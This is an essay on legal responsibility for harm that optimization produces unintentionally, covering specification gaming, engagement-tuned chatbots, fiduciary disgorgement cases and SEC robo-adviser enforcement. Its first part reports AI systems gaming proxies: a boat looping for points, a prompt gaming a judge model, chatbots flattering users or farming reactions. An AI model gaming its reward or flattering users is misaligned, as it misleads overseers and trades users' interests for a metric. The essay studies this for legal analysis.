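# Legal responsibility for harm that optimization produces and nobody intended

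## How a system tuned to one measure can turn against its users

Engineers now build much commercial software by choosing a quantity to raise, such as clicks, sales or the share of customers who come back, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the software until that quantity goes up, rather than writing out the rules themselves. Sometimes the behavior that raises the quantity also harms the people who use the product. For example, a video feed can keep teenagers awake, or an advertisement for a well-paid job can reach mostly men. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or, at first, knowing about it. Courts still have to decide whether the company must pay for the harm, give back its profit or change the product, and they mostly use doctrines developed for human trustees, sellers and employers.

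Companies cannot directly observe what people want, so their engineers tune systems to raise a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how recommendation systems treat clicks, likes, shares and dwell time (how long a user lingers on an item) as evidence of preference and well-being. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from one user to the next, so a system that learns from behavior learns mostly from those reactions. The system's recommendations then affect what people do next, and that behavior becomes its new training data.

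### Why optimization finds what nobody planned

Hilbert (2026) explains in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that in traditional programming, people supply data and a recipe, and the computer produces a result. In machine learning, people supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe. People therefore choose the goal but not the method, which they often cannot predict.

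*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example, a program that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that the score would track the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program stayed in a lagoon, circling and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

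Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give another example in *Specification gaming*. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming that a system learns because training rewarded it, or that it pursues to get a higher score. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) use "specification gaming" only for what models do once in use, and they found such behavior in every model they tested.

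Systems tuned to one measure keep turning against their users partly because a single measure loses information. People want replies that are true, kind, useful and safe, but training reduces these qualities to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression and points out that it gives very different behaviors the same score. A sound proof and a fabricated one may score equally well, and if the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training drifts toward it. The paper counts flattery, which the field calls sycophancy, within the most common class of reward hacking, the kind that exploits surface features of an answer.

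The risk also depends on how widely the optimizer searches. A weak optimizer tries few alternatives and tends to stay near what its designers had in mind. A strong one may reach an intricate solution that the weak one would miss so, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, a small error in the objective matters more as the algorithm improves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare the problem to drafting a statute without loopholes when clever people have an interest in finding them. Unlike a tax lawyer, however, an optimizer can exploit a loophole without recognizing it as one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses that keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate a system's behavior on the scorer's mistakes. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automated change to a prompt raised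 the rate at which a judging model approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change did this by imitating vocabulary the judge favored, and the system became no more precise at its actual job of identifying defects.

The problem is not limited to old video games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of learned behavior that surprised the people who built the system, drawn from the work of more than a hundred researchers. The cases were chosen for their interest, so they cannot show how often such surprises occur, but they do show that expert designers can fail to foresee them even when watching closely.

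### When a proxy is hackable

An inaccurate proxy causes harm when it ranks answers in the wrong order. If a scorer adds five points to every answer, all its scores are wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so training produces the same result as accurate scores would.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Call a complete way of behaving a policy. Let P be the average score that a policy earns on the proxy, and T the average score it would earn on the true objective. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two available policies, A and B, such that

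P(B) > P(A) and T(B) < T(A).

A proxy is hackable if some change of behavior raises it while lowering what people care about, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a score of 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value at 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, since it ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable because switching to a choice of rooms with a higher score never leaves the owner worse off.

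Incomplete proxies are safe only in rare cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may choose among all policies, including those that mix actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two measures scores all policies the same. A system that can mix its actions freely can give up a little of one thing for a little of another, and if the two measures weigh any of these things differently, some small trade will raise one measure and lower the other. When the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, unhackable proxies outside these two cases always exist.

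In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world of limited resources in which people care about several things and the proxy measures only some of them. They prove that if optimization settles down, everything the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. One of their examples is a content feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. A balanced feed could have 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimization ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first and falls later, so early results can make the system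 look better than it turns out to be.

These results show what can happen, and Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable proxy need not be hacked, because training may never reach the bad policy. They cite experiments with deliberately faulty proxies, in which optimization went wrong in five of nine settings. The definition is also very strict, since a trivial loss counts as much as a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes limiting the term "reward hacking" to cases where the proxy was a reasonable stand-in to begin with and the true result falls below a stated threshold. A court would also want to know whether the measure was a sensible one to choose and how badly people fared.

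### An assistant that learns to flatter

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and rewards it whenever a user returns the following week. The assistant can give users candid answers or flattering ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of reply | Users who return next week | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 40% | 10 |
| Flattering | 46% | 4 |

The training procedure produces both candid and flattering replies, records which users come back, and makes the kind that preceded more returns more likely. Here it favors flattery. Moving from candor to flattery raises the proxy from 40 to 46 and lowers the true objective from 10 to 4, so the two meet the definition of a hackable pair.

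Training also favors more flattery until every reply is flattering. If a share p of the replies is flattering, the return rate is 40 + 6p percent and the average worth is 10 − 6p. Each additional percentage point of return therefore takes one unit of value from the user, all the way to p = 1. The benefit of extra return visits does not make up for the worse advice. If the odds of returning stay the same every week, a user of the candid assistant collects 10 ÷ 0.60, or about 16.7 in total, against 4 ÷ 0.54, or about 7.4, for a user of the flattering one.

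No company document contains an instruction to flatter users, and an investigator who searched the staff's email for "flattery" might find nothing. The result is an *unplanned conflict*, a clash between the firm's interest and the user's that tuning produced and no person chose. If flattery had brought back only 38% of users, tuning for the same objective would have made the assistant candid. Whoever picked "returns next week" chose neither kind of reply. Which one the assistant learned depended on which brought more users back, and perhaps nobody had measured that.

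Companies have run tests close to this one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports a thirty-day trial in which selecting a chatbot's replies by predicted user behavior raised retention by up to 30.3%. The trial shows that the choice of replies can greatly affect how often users return, but not that those users were worse off. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a conflict between the measure and users' interests. A team at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a message, and compared three versions on live traffic. The most strongly tuned version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users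 often give a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, and so farewells and hearts went together in the training data. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. ChatGPT, a widely used product, became flattering in the same way.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade blame by state of mind. The usual American definitions of the four highest grades come from the Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for criminal statutes. Civil claims use similar ideas less systematically. Because a company has no mind, in practice lawyers look at what its employees wanted, knew and should have noticed.

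| Rung | What a claimant must show | In the case of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The firm wanted the harmful result | Managers set out to give users worse advice because it keeps them coming back |
| Knowledge | The firm was practically certain of the result, whether or not it wanted it | Managers read a test showing that the advice gets worse, and release the assistant anyway |
| Recklessness | The firm was aware of a serious risk and disregarded it without justification | An engineer warns that rewarding returns may breed flattery, and the firm skips the check |
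| Negligence | The firm failed to take the care a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm | Nobody considered flattery, though a careful developer would have tested for it |
| Strict liability | No intent, knowledge or carelessness, only the harm and the other elements of the claim | The firm tested carefully, missed the problem and still pays |

Claims that require *scienter*, a guilty state of mind that usually means intent or recklessness, are hard to bring against a firm whose software drifted into harm. Negligence requires less, but a court must still decide what the firm should have foreseen. Although nobody predicted the lagoon in the boat race, researchers have been publishing such cases for a decade, and a developer who rewards return visits today can hardly be surprised that something other than good advice brings people back. Much depends on whether the firm should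 have expected this particular pattern or only some pattern of this kind. A firm that never looked for such patterns will lose more often under the more general test.

### Three moments at which to judge a firm

The same firm can look guilty or innocent depending on when one examines its conduct.

The choice of objective is nearly always deliberate and often well documented. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots through 15 versions with the stated goal of raising engagement, and reports gains of up to 19.4% in how deeply people engaged. Hilbert calls the choice of objective the founding intentional act of any machine learning system. That choice can be blameworthy even when nobody means harm. He cites a health-care algorithm whose designers used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. As a result, Black patients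 had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access to extra care.

The next element is the pattern that emerged, in this case flattery. Hilbert argues that an unbroken chain of human choices connects the objective to every output, though he allows that unforeseeable results weaken responsibility. His argument is persuasive about who should answer for the output, but less so about what those people intended. People can intend to raise return rates without intending to flatter, and in the worked example the same intention could have produced candor. A rule based only on effects can prohibit the pattern itself, but if a rule requires scienter, the evidence for it must come from elsewhere in the sequence of events.

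That evidence often comes from what the firm did after *notice*, meaning information that gave it knowledge of the harm, or would have given it to a reasonable firm. Suppose an analyst at the assistant company circulates a chart showing that replies have become more flattering and less useful. Until then the flattery was an accident of tuning. If managers read the chart and leave the reward unchanged, they have decided to let the flattery continue, and the case may rise from negligence to recklessness or knowledge. Han and colleagues had such information about their goodbyes, and they treated the problem as a limit on how hard to tune for hearts. Other firms have an incentive to avoid measuring what users lose, so that no such chart exists. The second half of the definition of notice is meant to cover those firms.

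How much each moment counts depends on what a body of law is for. Fiduciary law protects people who entrust their affairs to others, such as trustees or investment advisers, by imposing a duty of loyalty, which requires the fiduciary to act for them and not for itself. Consumer protection law protects people's ability to make their own choices in the market, free of deception and unfair treatment. Discrimination law protects people from losing jobs, housing or credit because of a trait such as race or sex. In some settings it also protects them from neutral practices that burden one group more than another without adequate justification.

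## Fiduciary law: honest trustees who still had to give up their profits

A defendant's state of mind matters less in fiduciary law than almost anywhere else in civil law. Trustees, company directors and lawyers are all fiduciaries, and American investment advisers owe a comparable duty under statute. When fiduciaries profit from their position without permission from the principal, the person they act for, a court can order *disgorgement*, making them hand over the gain whether or not the principal lost anything. English courts have made such orders against people whose honesty nobody questioned. Those cases are the closest precedent for profits from a conflict of interest that nobody planned, but they apply only if the firm is a fiduciary, and most firms are not.

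### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

The no-conflict rule forbids fiduciaries from acting where their own interest conflicts, or may conflict, with their duty. Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, cites a Victorian case in which a railway company ordered iron brackets to hold its rails in place from a firm in which its chairman was a partner. The chairman had a duty to get the company the lowest price, but he stood to profit from a higher one through his firm. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let the firm enforce the contract, regardless of whether the price was fair.

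The no-profit rule forbids fiduciaries to keep a profit they make from their position unless the principal consents after hearing all the material facts. Judges and textbook writers disagree about whether this rule is only a branch of the no-conflict rule. If it is a separate rule, a claimant need only trace the profit to the position and need not prove a conflict. That would help a claimant whose evidence of conflict is hard to extract from a trained model.

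Lawyers usually trace the no-profit rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse him of fraud, and conceded that it might seem hard to make the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and pay over what he had earned from it. Lord King thought the danger of any other rule was too obvious to need explaining. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), Lord Leggatt explained that a trustee who may take the lease after a refusal might engineer the refusal, or not try very hard to prevent it.

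### A solicitor who enriched the trust

The House of Lords' decision in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966) is harder to accept. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, came to think that the only remedy was for someone to buy control of the company and sell its unprofitable parts. The trust had neither the money nor the power to buy more shares. One of its trustees, an accountant named Fox, testified that he would not have considered a purchase by the trust "under any circumstances". Boardman and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, therefore bought the shares with their own money and at their own risk.

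In *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, Hicks reconstructs the purchase from the printed case papers. Boardman negotiated for nearly two years, and for part of that time he told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust. In this way he obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the factories. He and Tom Phipps then bought a block of 14,567 shares at £4 10s each, in a company whose assets Boardman had earlier put at about £10 a share. Once in control, they sold parts of the business and paid capital out to every shareholder, including the trust. Tom's brother John, another beneficiary, gained from this and then sued.

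John Phipps won at every level, though the House of Lords split three to two. The majority held that Boardman and Tom Phipps had exploited information and an opportunity that came to them while they were acting for the trust. John could claim five-eighteenths of the profit, which was his share of the estate, after an allowance for the two men's work and skill, which the trial judge said should be liberal. Neither their good faith nor the money they had made for the trust was a defense. Fox had testified that he was "only too glad" to see them buy, but the trial judge found that the trustees had not consented to the two men keeping the profit.

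### Why the court refused to soften the rule in 2025

The defendants in *Rukhadze* had behaved much worse. After a Georgian billionaire died in 2008, his family needed help to find and recover assets hidden around the world. The defendants held senior positions at the business that was providing this help and negotiating a contract for it. While still there, they planned to take the work for themselves and criticized the business to the family. They resigned in 2011 and made a net profit of $179 million from the work. The trial judge found that they had acted in bad faith, but let them keep 25% of the profit for their effort and skill, and ordered them to pay about $134 million plus interest.

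On appeal, the defendants asked to keep at least half of the profits, because the trial judge had found that, without any breach, the two sides would most likely have agreed to split them equally. Their argument relied on the "but-for" test of causation, which courts usually apply when they award compensation and which compares what happened with what would have happened without the wrong. To agree, the court would have had to depart from *Boardman* and from an earlier House of Lords decision, *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*. In *Regal*, directors had to surrender their profit from a cinema venture even though their company could find only £2,000 of the £5,000 needed and they had put in much of the rest themselves. All seven justices who heard the appeal refused the defendants' request.

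Lord Briggs, writing for a majority of four, held that the profit belongs to the principal from the moment it arrives. That makes the claim more like one for a debt than one for damages, and nobody can reduce a debt by arguing about what might have happened. He also held that the proposed test would weaken the deterrent. Fiduciaries now know that they must stay out of a conflict or get permission first. Under the proposed test they could go ahead, keep quiet, and argue later that they would have been given permission. He rejected the suggestion that public disgrace would deter them well enough, because few principals would pay for a lawsuit whose outcome depended on hypothetical facts that the fiduciary knew best. He thought the allowance for work and skill already dealt with undue harshness.

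The rule does not cover everything a fiduciary earns. Lord Briggs would ask whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage that came with the position, or to activity that the fiduciary should have avoided altogether. The trial judge had excluded a later investment worth $54.4 million because it was too weakly connected to the recovery work. Wilde finds the majority's test very vague and argues that some future fiduciaries may escape liability on what is in effect a but-for test.

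Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but doubted whether *Boardman* and *Regal* were right about honest people. He saw no policy reason to punish fiduciaries who act openly, risk their own money and make the principal richer in a way that was otherwise impossible, and he would have seriously considered a challenge on such facts. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, rates the chance of the court overruling those decisions as very low even on such facts. His doubts would in any case do little to help a firm whose optimizer worked against its clients, because they concerned honest fiduciaries who had left the principal better off. The assistant that learned to flatter, for example, left its users worse off.

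### Whether the reasons for strictness fit an optimizer

A common justification for the strict rules is that motives are hard to prove and the fiduciary controls the evidence. Wilde finds this justification in *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), where the Court of Appeal observed that what might have happened often depends on matters that only the fiduciary knows. The majority in *Rukhadze* relied instead on what Lord Briggs gave as the fundamental reason, "human frailty in the face of temptation". He wrote that the refusal to consider hypotheticals had nothing to do with difficulty of proof.

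The argument from evidence applies only partly to software. A firm that runs an AI assistant holds the training records, the experiments and the model itself, while each user sees only their own conversations. There may also be no motive to find, since no employee wanted the assistant to flatter users. But a model, unlike a trustee's mind, can be run again under different conditions. The firm can train a second version on another objective, compare the two, and give a court quite good evidence of what would have happened without the conflict.

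A fiduciary would gain little from that evidence. Suppose the firm behind the flattering assistant is a fiduciary, its million users have not consented, and it earns $1 for each user who returns the next week. Flattery brings back 460,000 people, and the firm proves by experiment that candor would have brought back 400,000. Lord Burrows, who also wrote separately in *Rukhadze*, notes that in trademark law a court may ask what the trader would have sold without the offending sign. Under that approach the firm would hand over $60,000. But a fiduciary may not subtract what it could have earned lawfully, so the whole $460,000 is at risk, less expenses and any allowance. The firm could best reply that most of the money did not come from the conflict, an argument the majority's loose test of connection leaves open.

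In *Bray v Ford* (1896), in a passage judges still quote, Lord Herschell warned of the danger that a fiduciary would be "swayed by interest rather than by duty". An optimizer that raises a firm's revenue serves the firm's interest by design, and it lacks the conscience that restrains many trustees. Software feels no temptation, but the people who choose its objective and decide what to measure do. Lord Burrows accepted that the rule is useful even when fiduciaries mean well, because they may deceive themselves about whether they are acting honestly. A product team that takes rising retention as proof of satisfied users may be deceiving itself in the same way. If the firm must give up the profit anyway, the team has less reason to avoid finding out whether users are satisfied.

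Strict liability cannot deter the particular pattern if the firm had no way to predict it, but the firm did choose to tune an adviser on a quantity that pays the firm. Liability makes that choice expensive, which gives the firm a reason to tune on something else or to test what happens to clients. Critics of *Boardman* would recognize the drawback, which is that some firms will give up useful software rather than risk their profits on a model they cannot fully inspect.

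### Whether a conflict can exist if nobody knew of it

None of these cases settles the point, because every defendant knew the important facts. The trustee in *Keech* knew that he was taking the lease, and Boardman knew that he was buying the shares. They thought they were behaving properly, which is different from not knowing that one's interest differs from the client's.

Several parts of the doctrine nevertheless favor the client. Courts decide whether there is a conflict by asking whether a reasonable person would see "a real sensible possibility of conflict", a test that Lord Upjohn proposed in his dissent in *Boardman* and later courts adopted. A reasonable person can see such a possibility when a firm gives advice and earns money each time the client comes back, even if nobody can foresee that the software will learn to flatter. On this reasoning, the conflict begins when the firm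 chooses the objective, before the software learns to flatter. The UK Supreme Court majority also held that the duty to hand over a profit can arise without any earlier breach, so a client might succeed under the no-profit rule even if the conflict was too obscure for a reasonable person to notice.

The best argument for the firm comes from *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, where Lord Justice Millett wrote that breach of fiduciary duty means disloyalty and that "mere incompetence is not enough". His example was a servant who loyally does his incompetent best. A firm could say that it picked a sensible proxy objective and tuned it badly. If the mistake brought the firm nothing, that argument should succeed, and the client's claim should be in negligence instead. The argument is much weaker if the mistake keeps bringing the firm money. Keeping that money after learning where it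 came from would look like disloyalty on any view, and the majority's reasoning suggests that the money was never the firm's to keep.

### How a client can consent to a conflict nobody could describe

A fiduciary's main way to avoid liability is to obtain informed consent, which requires disclosing every material fact. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) that what counts as full disclosure depends on the circumstances. A firm cannot disclose a pattern that it has not discovered. It also cannot argue that clients would have agreed if asked, because the court refused to consider that kind of hypothetical in *Rukhadze*.

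The firm can still disclose which quantity it tunes for, who earns money when that quantity rises, and which effects on clients it has tested. It could tell clients that it tunes the assistant to bring them back and has not checked whether this makes the advice worse. No court has decided whether clients who agree after such a warning have given informed consent. There is a reasonable case that they have, because people can knowingly accept a risk of uncertain size if they understand its source. The case weakens as the warning gets vaguer, because a client told only that the software may behave unexpectedly does not learn whose interest it may serve.

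Such consent would also stop being valid once a test shows that the assistant flatters people and that their decisions suffer, because that is a material fact. The firm then has to tell its clients or change the assistant. Until it has valid consent, the fiduciary bears the risk of its own ignorance. This rule is justified, though it may seem harsh, because the client did not choose the objective and cannot test the model. Lord Briggs advised human fiduciaries to stay out of the conflicting activity, get consent, or end the relationship first, and his advice would apply equally well here.

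### Car dealers and company directors

These rules apply only to fiduciaries, and *Hopcraft* shows how easily a commercial adviser can fall outside the category. Three sets of customers bought cars on credit. In each case the dealer found the loan, presented it to the customer and collected a commission from the lender. The customers heard about the commissions vaguely or not at all. They argued that the dealers owed them loyalty and that the commissions were bribes or secret profits.

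The court disagreed. Fiduciary duties arise when someone takes on responsibility for another person's property or affairs and knows, or ought to know, that the other expects loyalty in return. A car dealer is plainly trying to sell a car, and no sensible onlooker would think the dealer gives up that aim by offering to find a loan. The court said that an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. The dealers also had no authority to enter into contracts on the customers' behalf.

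One customer, Mr. Johnson, still won, under a consumer credit statute that lets courts reopen unfair lending relationships. The commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The court awarded him the commission with interest. A shopping site or a free chatbot has a commercial interest at least as visible as a car dealer's, so an English court would probably not find that it owes its users loyalty merely because it recommends things. Those users would have to rely on consumer law, as Mr. Johnson did.

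Company directors are fiduciaries, but they owe their loyalty to the company, not to its customers. The law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is also far more lenient than *Boardman* when directors are accused of failing to notice something. The state's Court of Chancery set out the standard in *Caremark* (1996), and its Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems or by consciously ignoring the one they had. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders' suit failed because the bank had a reporting system and nothing suggested that the directors knew it was not working.

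Suppose shareholders of the assistant company sue its board over the flattery. Directors who set up a review process that missed the problem would almost certainly win, while directors who read the analyst's chart and deliberately did nothing would be at greater risk of liability. The difference from *Boardman* makes sense if the law is stricter about making people give up profits than about making them pay for losses. Boardman had profited from his position. A director who fails to notice a problem usually has no such profit to give up, so liability would mean paying for a loss.

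### Whether platforms and AI agents owe loyalty

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law should treat some online companies as fiduciaries for the data they collect. Like a doctor's patients, their users reveal a great deal, depend on the service and cannot check what happens to the information. Balkin proposed lighter duties than a doctor's, which would let the companies keep earning money from data as long as they did not betray users' trust. The full no-profit rule would hardly allow this, since an advertising business profits from its position with users.

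Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a Delaware company must already serve its stockholders, and if the company lives on targeted advertising, stockholders gain from practices that a loyal adviser would avoid. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to both groups, and feared that the fiduciary label would draw attention away from reforms to the business model and to market power. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first. That answers the legal objection, but the practical one is stronger, because a company that depends for its income on practices that conflict with users' interests will keep tuning its products toward them, even if the law calls it a fiduciary.

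Other writers have treated loyalty as a design problem. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues, urged developers to make a system's loyalty to its user an explicit goal alongside fairness and privacy. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described a procedure in which designers identify the system's principals, work out what is in their interest and then check the system against it. This would help a trustee or adviser who wants to automate, but the check needs some measure of the client's interest, and that measure will be another proxy with its own gaps.

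The case for loyalty is stronger when software acts for people as well as advising them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or paying for goods with the user's stored card. A shopping agent can spend its user's money, whereas the car dealers in *Hopcraft* could not commit their customers to a contract. The brief proposes placing a duty of loyalty on both developers, who train the underlying model, and deployers, who offer the agent to users. The software could not bear the duty because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment.

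Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect courts to create this duty on their own. The common law of agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and it treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. They therefore want Congress to legislate, starting with sectors such as health care and finance. They would base the law on the federal pensions statute of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They cite health care and finance firms, which already owe duties to patients or clients as well as to shareholders, as evidence that a company can manage both.

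Under the proposal, firms would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They would also have to keep the agent from steering users toward the firm's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would need the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions.

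The ban on steering would do most to catch unplanned conflicts because it depends on what the agent does. A travel agent that learned from commission data to book expensive partner hotels could put its firm in breach even if no employee had planned it. Disclosure of referral fees would help less, because users rarely see the options that an agent passed over. The brief says lawsuits have a similar problem, since users seldom notice the harm and each usually loses little. Disgorgement would help where individual losses are small, because a firm that takes a few dollars from each of a million users has a large gain to surrender.

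The proposed duty might not cover the flattering assistant, however, which earns money because people come back, not by sending them to a partner's hotel. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within that delegation, so it could exclude a chatbot that gives bad advice and leaves the user to act on it.

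## Schwab's automated adviser and the SEC's withdrawn rule on conflicts in software

English courts can take an unauthorized profit from a fiduciary who was not at fault. American law on investment advisers does require fault, though carelessness is enough under one important provision. The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 holds advisers to fiduciary standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. The same duties apply when a program gives the advice.

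### How Schwab set the cash share

Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, runs Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (a program that chooses and manages clients' investments). From March 2015 to November 2018, its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

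Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held, and that the program sought optimal returns. It also advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. But the SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions without reducing their risk, which is the usual reason for holding cash.

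A free service can still cost clients money, even though no fee appears on any statement. Suppose a client has $100,000 in the program, including $12,000 in cash, and the firm's bank lends the cash at 3% while paying the client 0.5%. The bank keeps $300 a year. If the client's other investments earn 6%, the $12,000 would have earned $720 there instead of $60. The client gives up $660 a year so that the firm can make $300.

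In June 2022 Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's charges. About $52 million was surrendered profit with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and pointed out that the SEC had acknowledged in its order that Schwab addressed the matters years before. No court tested the findings. Schwab still earned income from clients' cash in 2022, but by then it was telling customers to read about this before they enrolled.

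In a 2023 proposed rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, the SEC later summarized its allegations that Schwab had set the cash levels in advance because they guaranteed its affiliate a certain amount of revenue. People chose this conflict, and no optimizer discovered that cash was profitable, so the case does not show a regulator punishing an unplanned conflict. If Schwab had instead let a program choose the cash share and tuned it on the affiliate's revenue, the program might have arrived at the same percentages and cost clients just as much. The SEC would then have had no preset figure to cite, and the case would have depended more on what Schwab knew or should have found out.

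### Why honest advice can still be a fraud

The main authority on fault is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment. The price rose within days of each recommendation, and the firm sold at a profit without telling subscribers about any of these trades.

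The SEC asked for an injunction requiring the firm to disclose the practice. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its clients or that any client had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed. The Act forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, and Justice Goldberg, writing for the majority, held that Congress had not meant to make the SEC prove intent to injure or actual injury. Congress wanted to remove, or at least expose, every conflict that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that was not disinterested. The firm said it had believed in its recommendations, but the court replied that this did not matter because clients were entitled to judge for themselves whether their adviser was serving two masters.

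The decision appeals to people who want to apply it to software because it refers to unconscious bias. When Congress passed the Act, it had an SEC report in which one leading adviser emphasized subconscious motives. An optimizer tuned on revenue can bias advice in much the same way, and clients have the same reason to want to know about it.

The decision has limits, however. The SEC wanted only disclosure, which the court called a "mild prophylactic", and the court said other considerations might apply in a criminal case or a case to revoke an adviser's registration. It also observed that the firm had deliberately kept quiet. Like the trustee in *Keech*, the firm knew every fact that created the conflict, so the court did not need to decide what happens when an adviser does not know its advice is biased.

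### Which provisions negligence can satisfy

Judge Rogers (2019), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, distinguished the Act's provisions by the state of mind required to violate them.

| Provision | What it forbids | What the SEC must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 206(1) | Using a scheme to defraud clients | Scienter, meaning intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud |
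| Section 206(2) | A practice that operates as a fraud on clients, which includes failing to disclose a conflict | Negligence |
| Section 207 | Willfully leaving a required material fact out of a filing with the SEC | Intent to leave it out, perhaps including extreme recklessness |

The Robare Group, a small Houston adviser, managed about $150 million. Under an agreement that began in 2004, Fidelity, the investment company whose platform the firm used, paid it when clients held certain funds. The payments totaled about $400,000 over eight years, or roughly 2.5% of the firm's revenue. For years the firm's disclosures said only that its staff might receive "selling compensation" from a broker. The firm first mentioned the arrangement in December 2011, after Fidelity threatened to stop paying, and did not explain the payment formula until April 2014.

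The SEC accepted that the two owners had not tried to defraud anyone, and it found no proof that the payments had influenced their choice of investments. It still held them negligent, and the court agreed, because they knew about the conflict and their duty to disclose it, and a reasonable adviser with that knowledge would have disclosed it. Liability did not require proof that clients were harmed.

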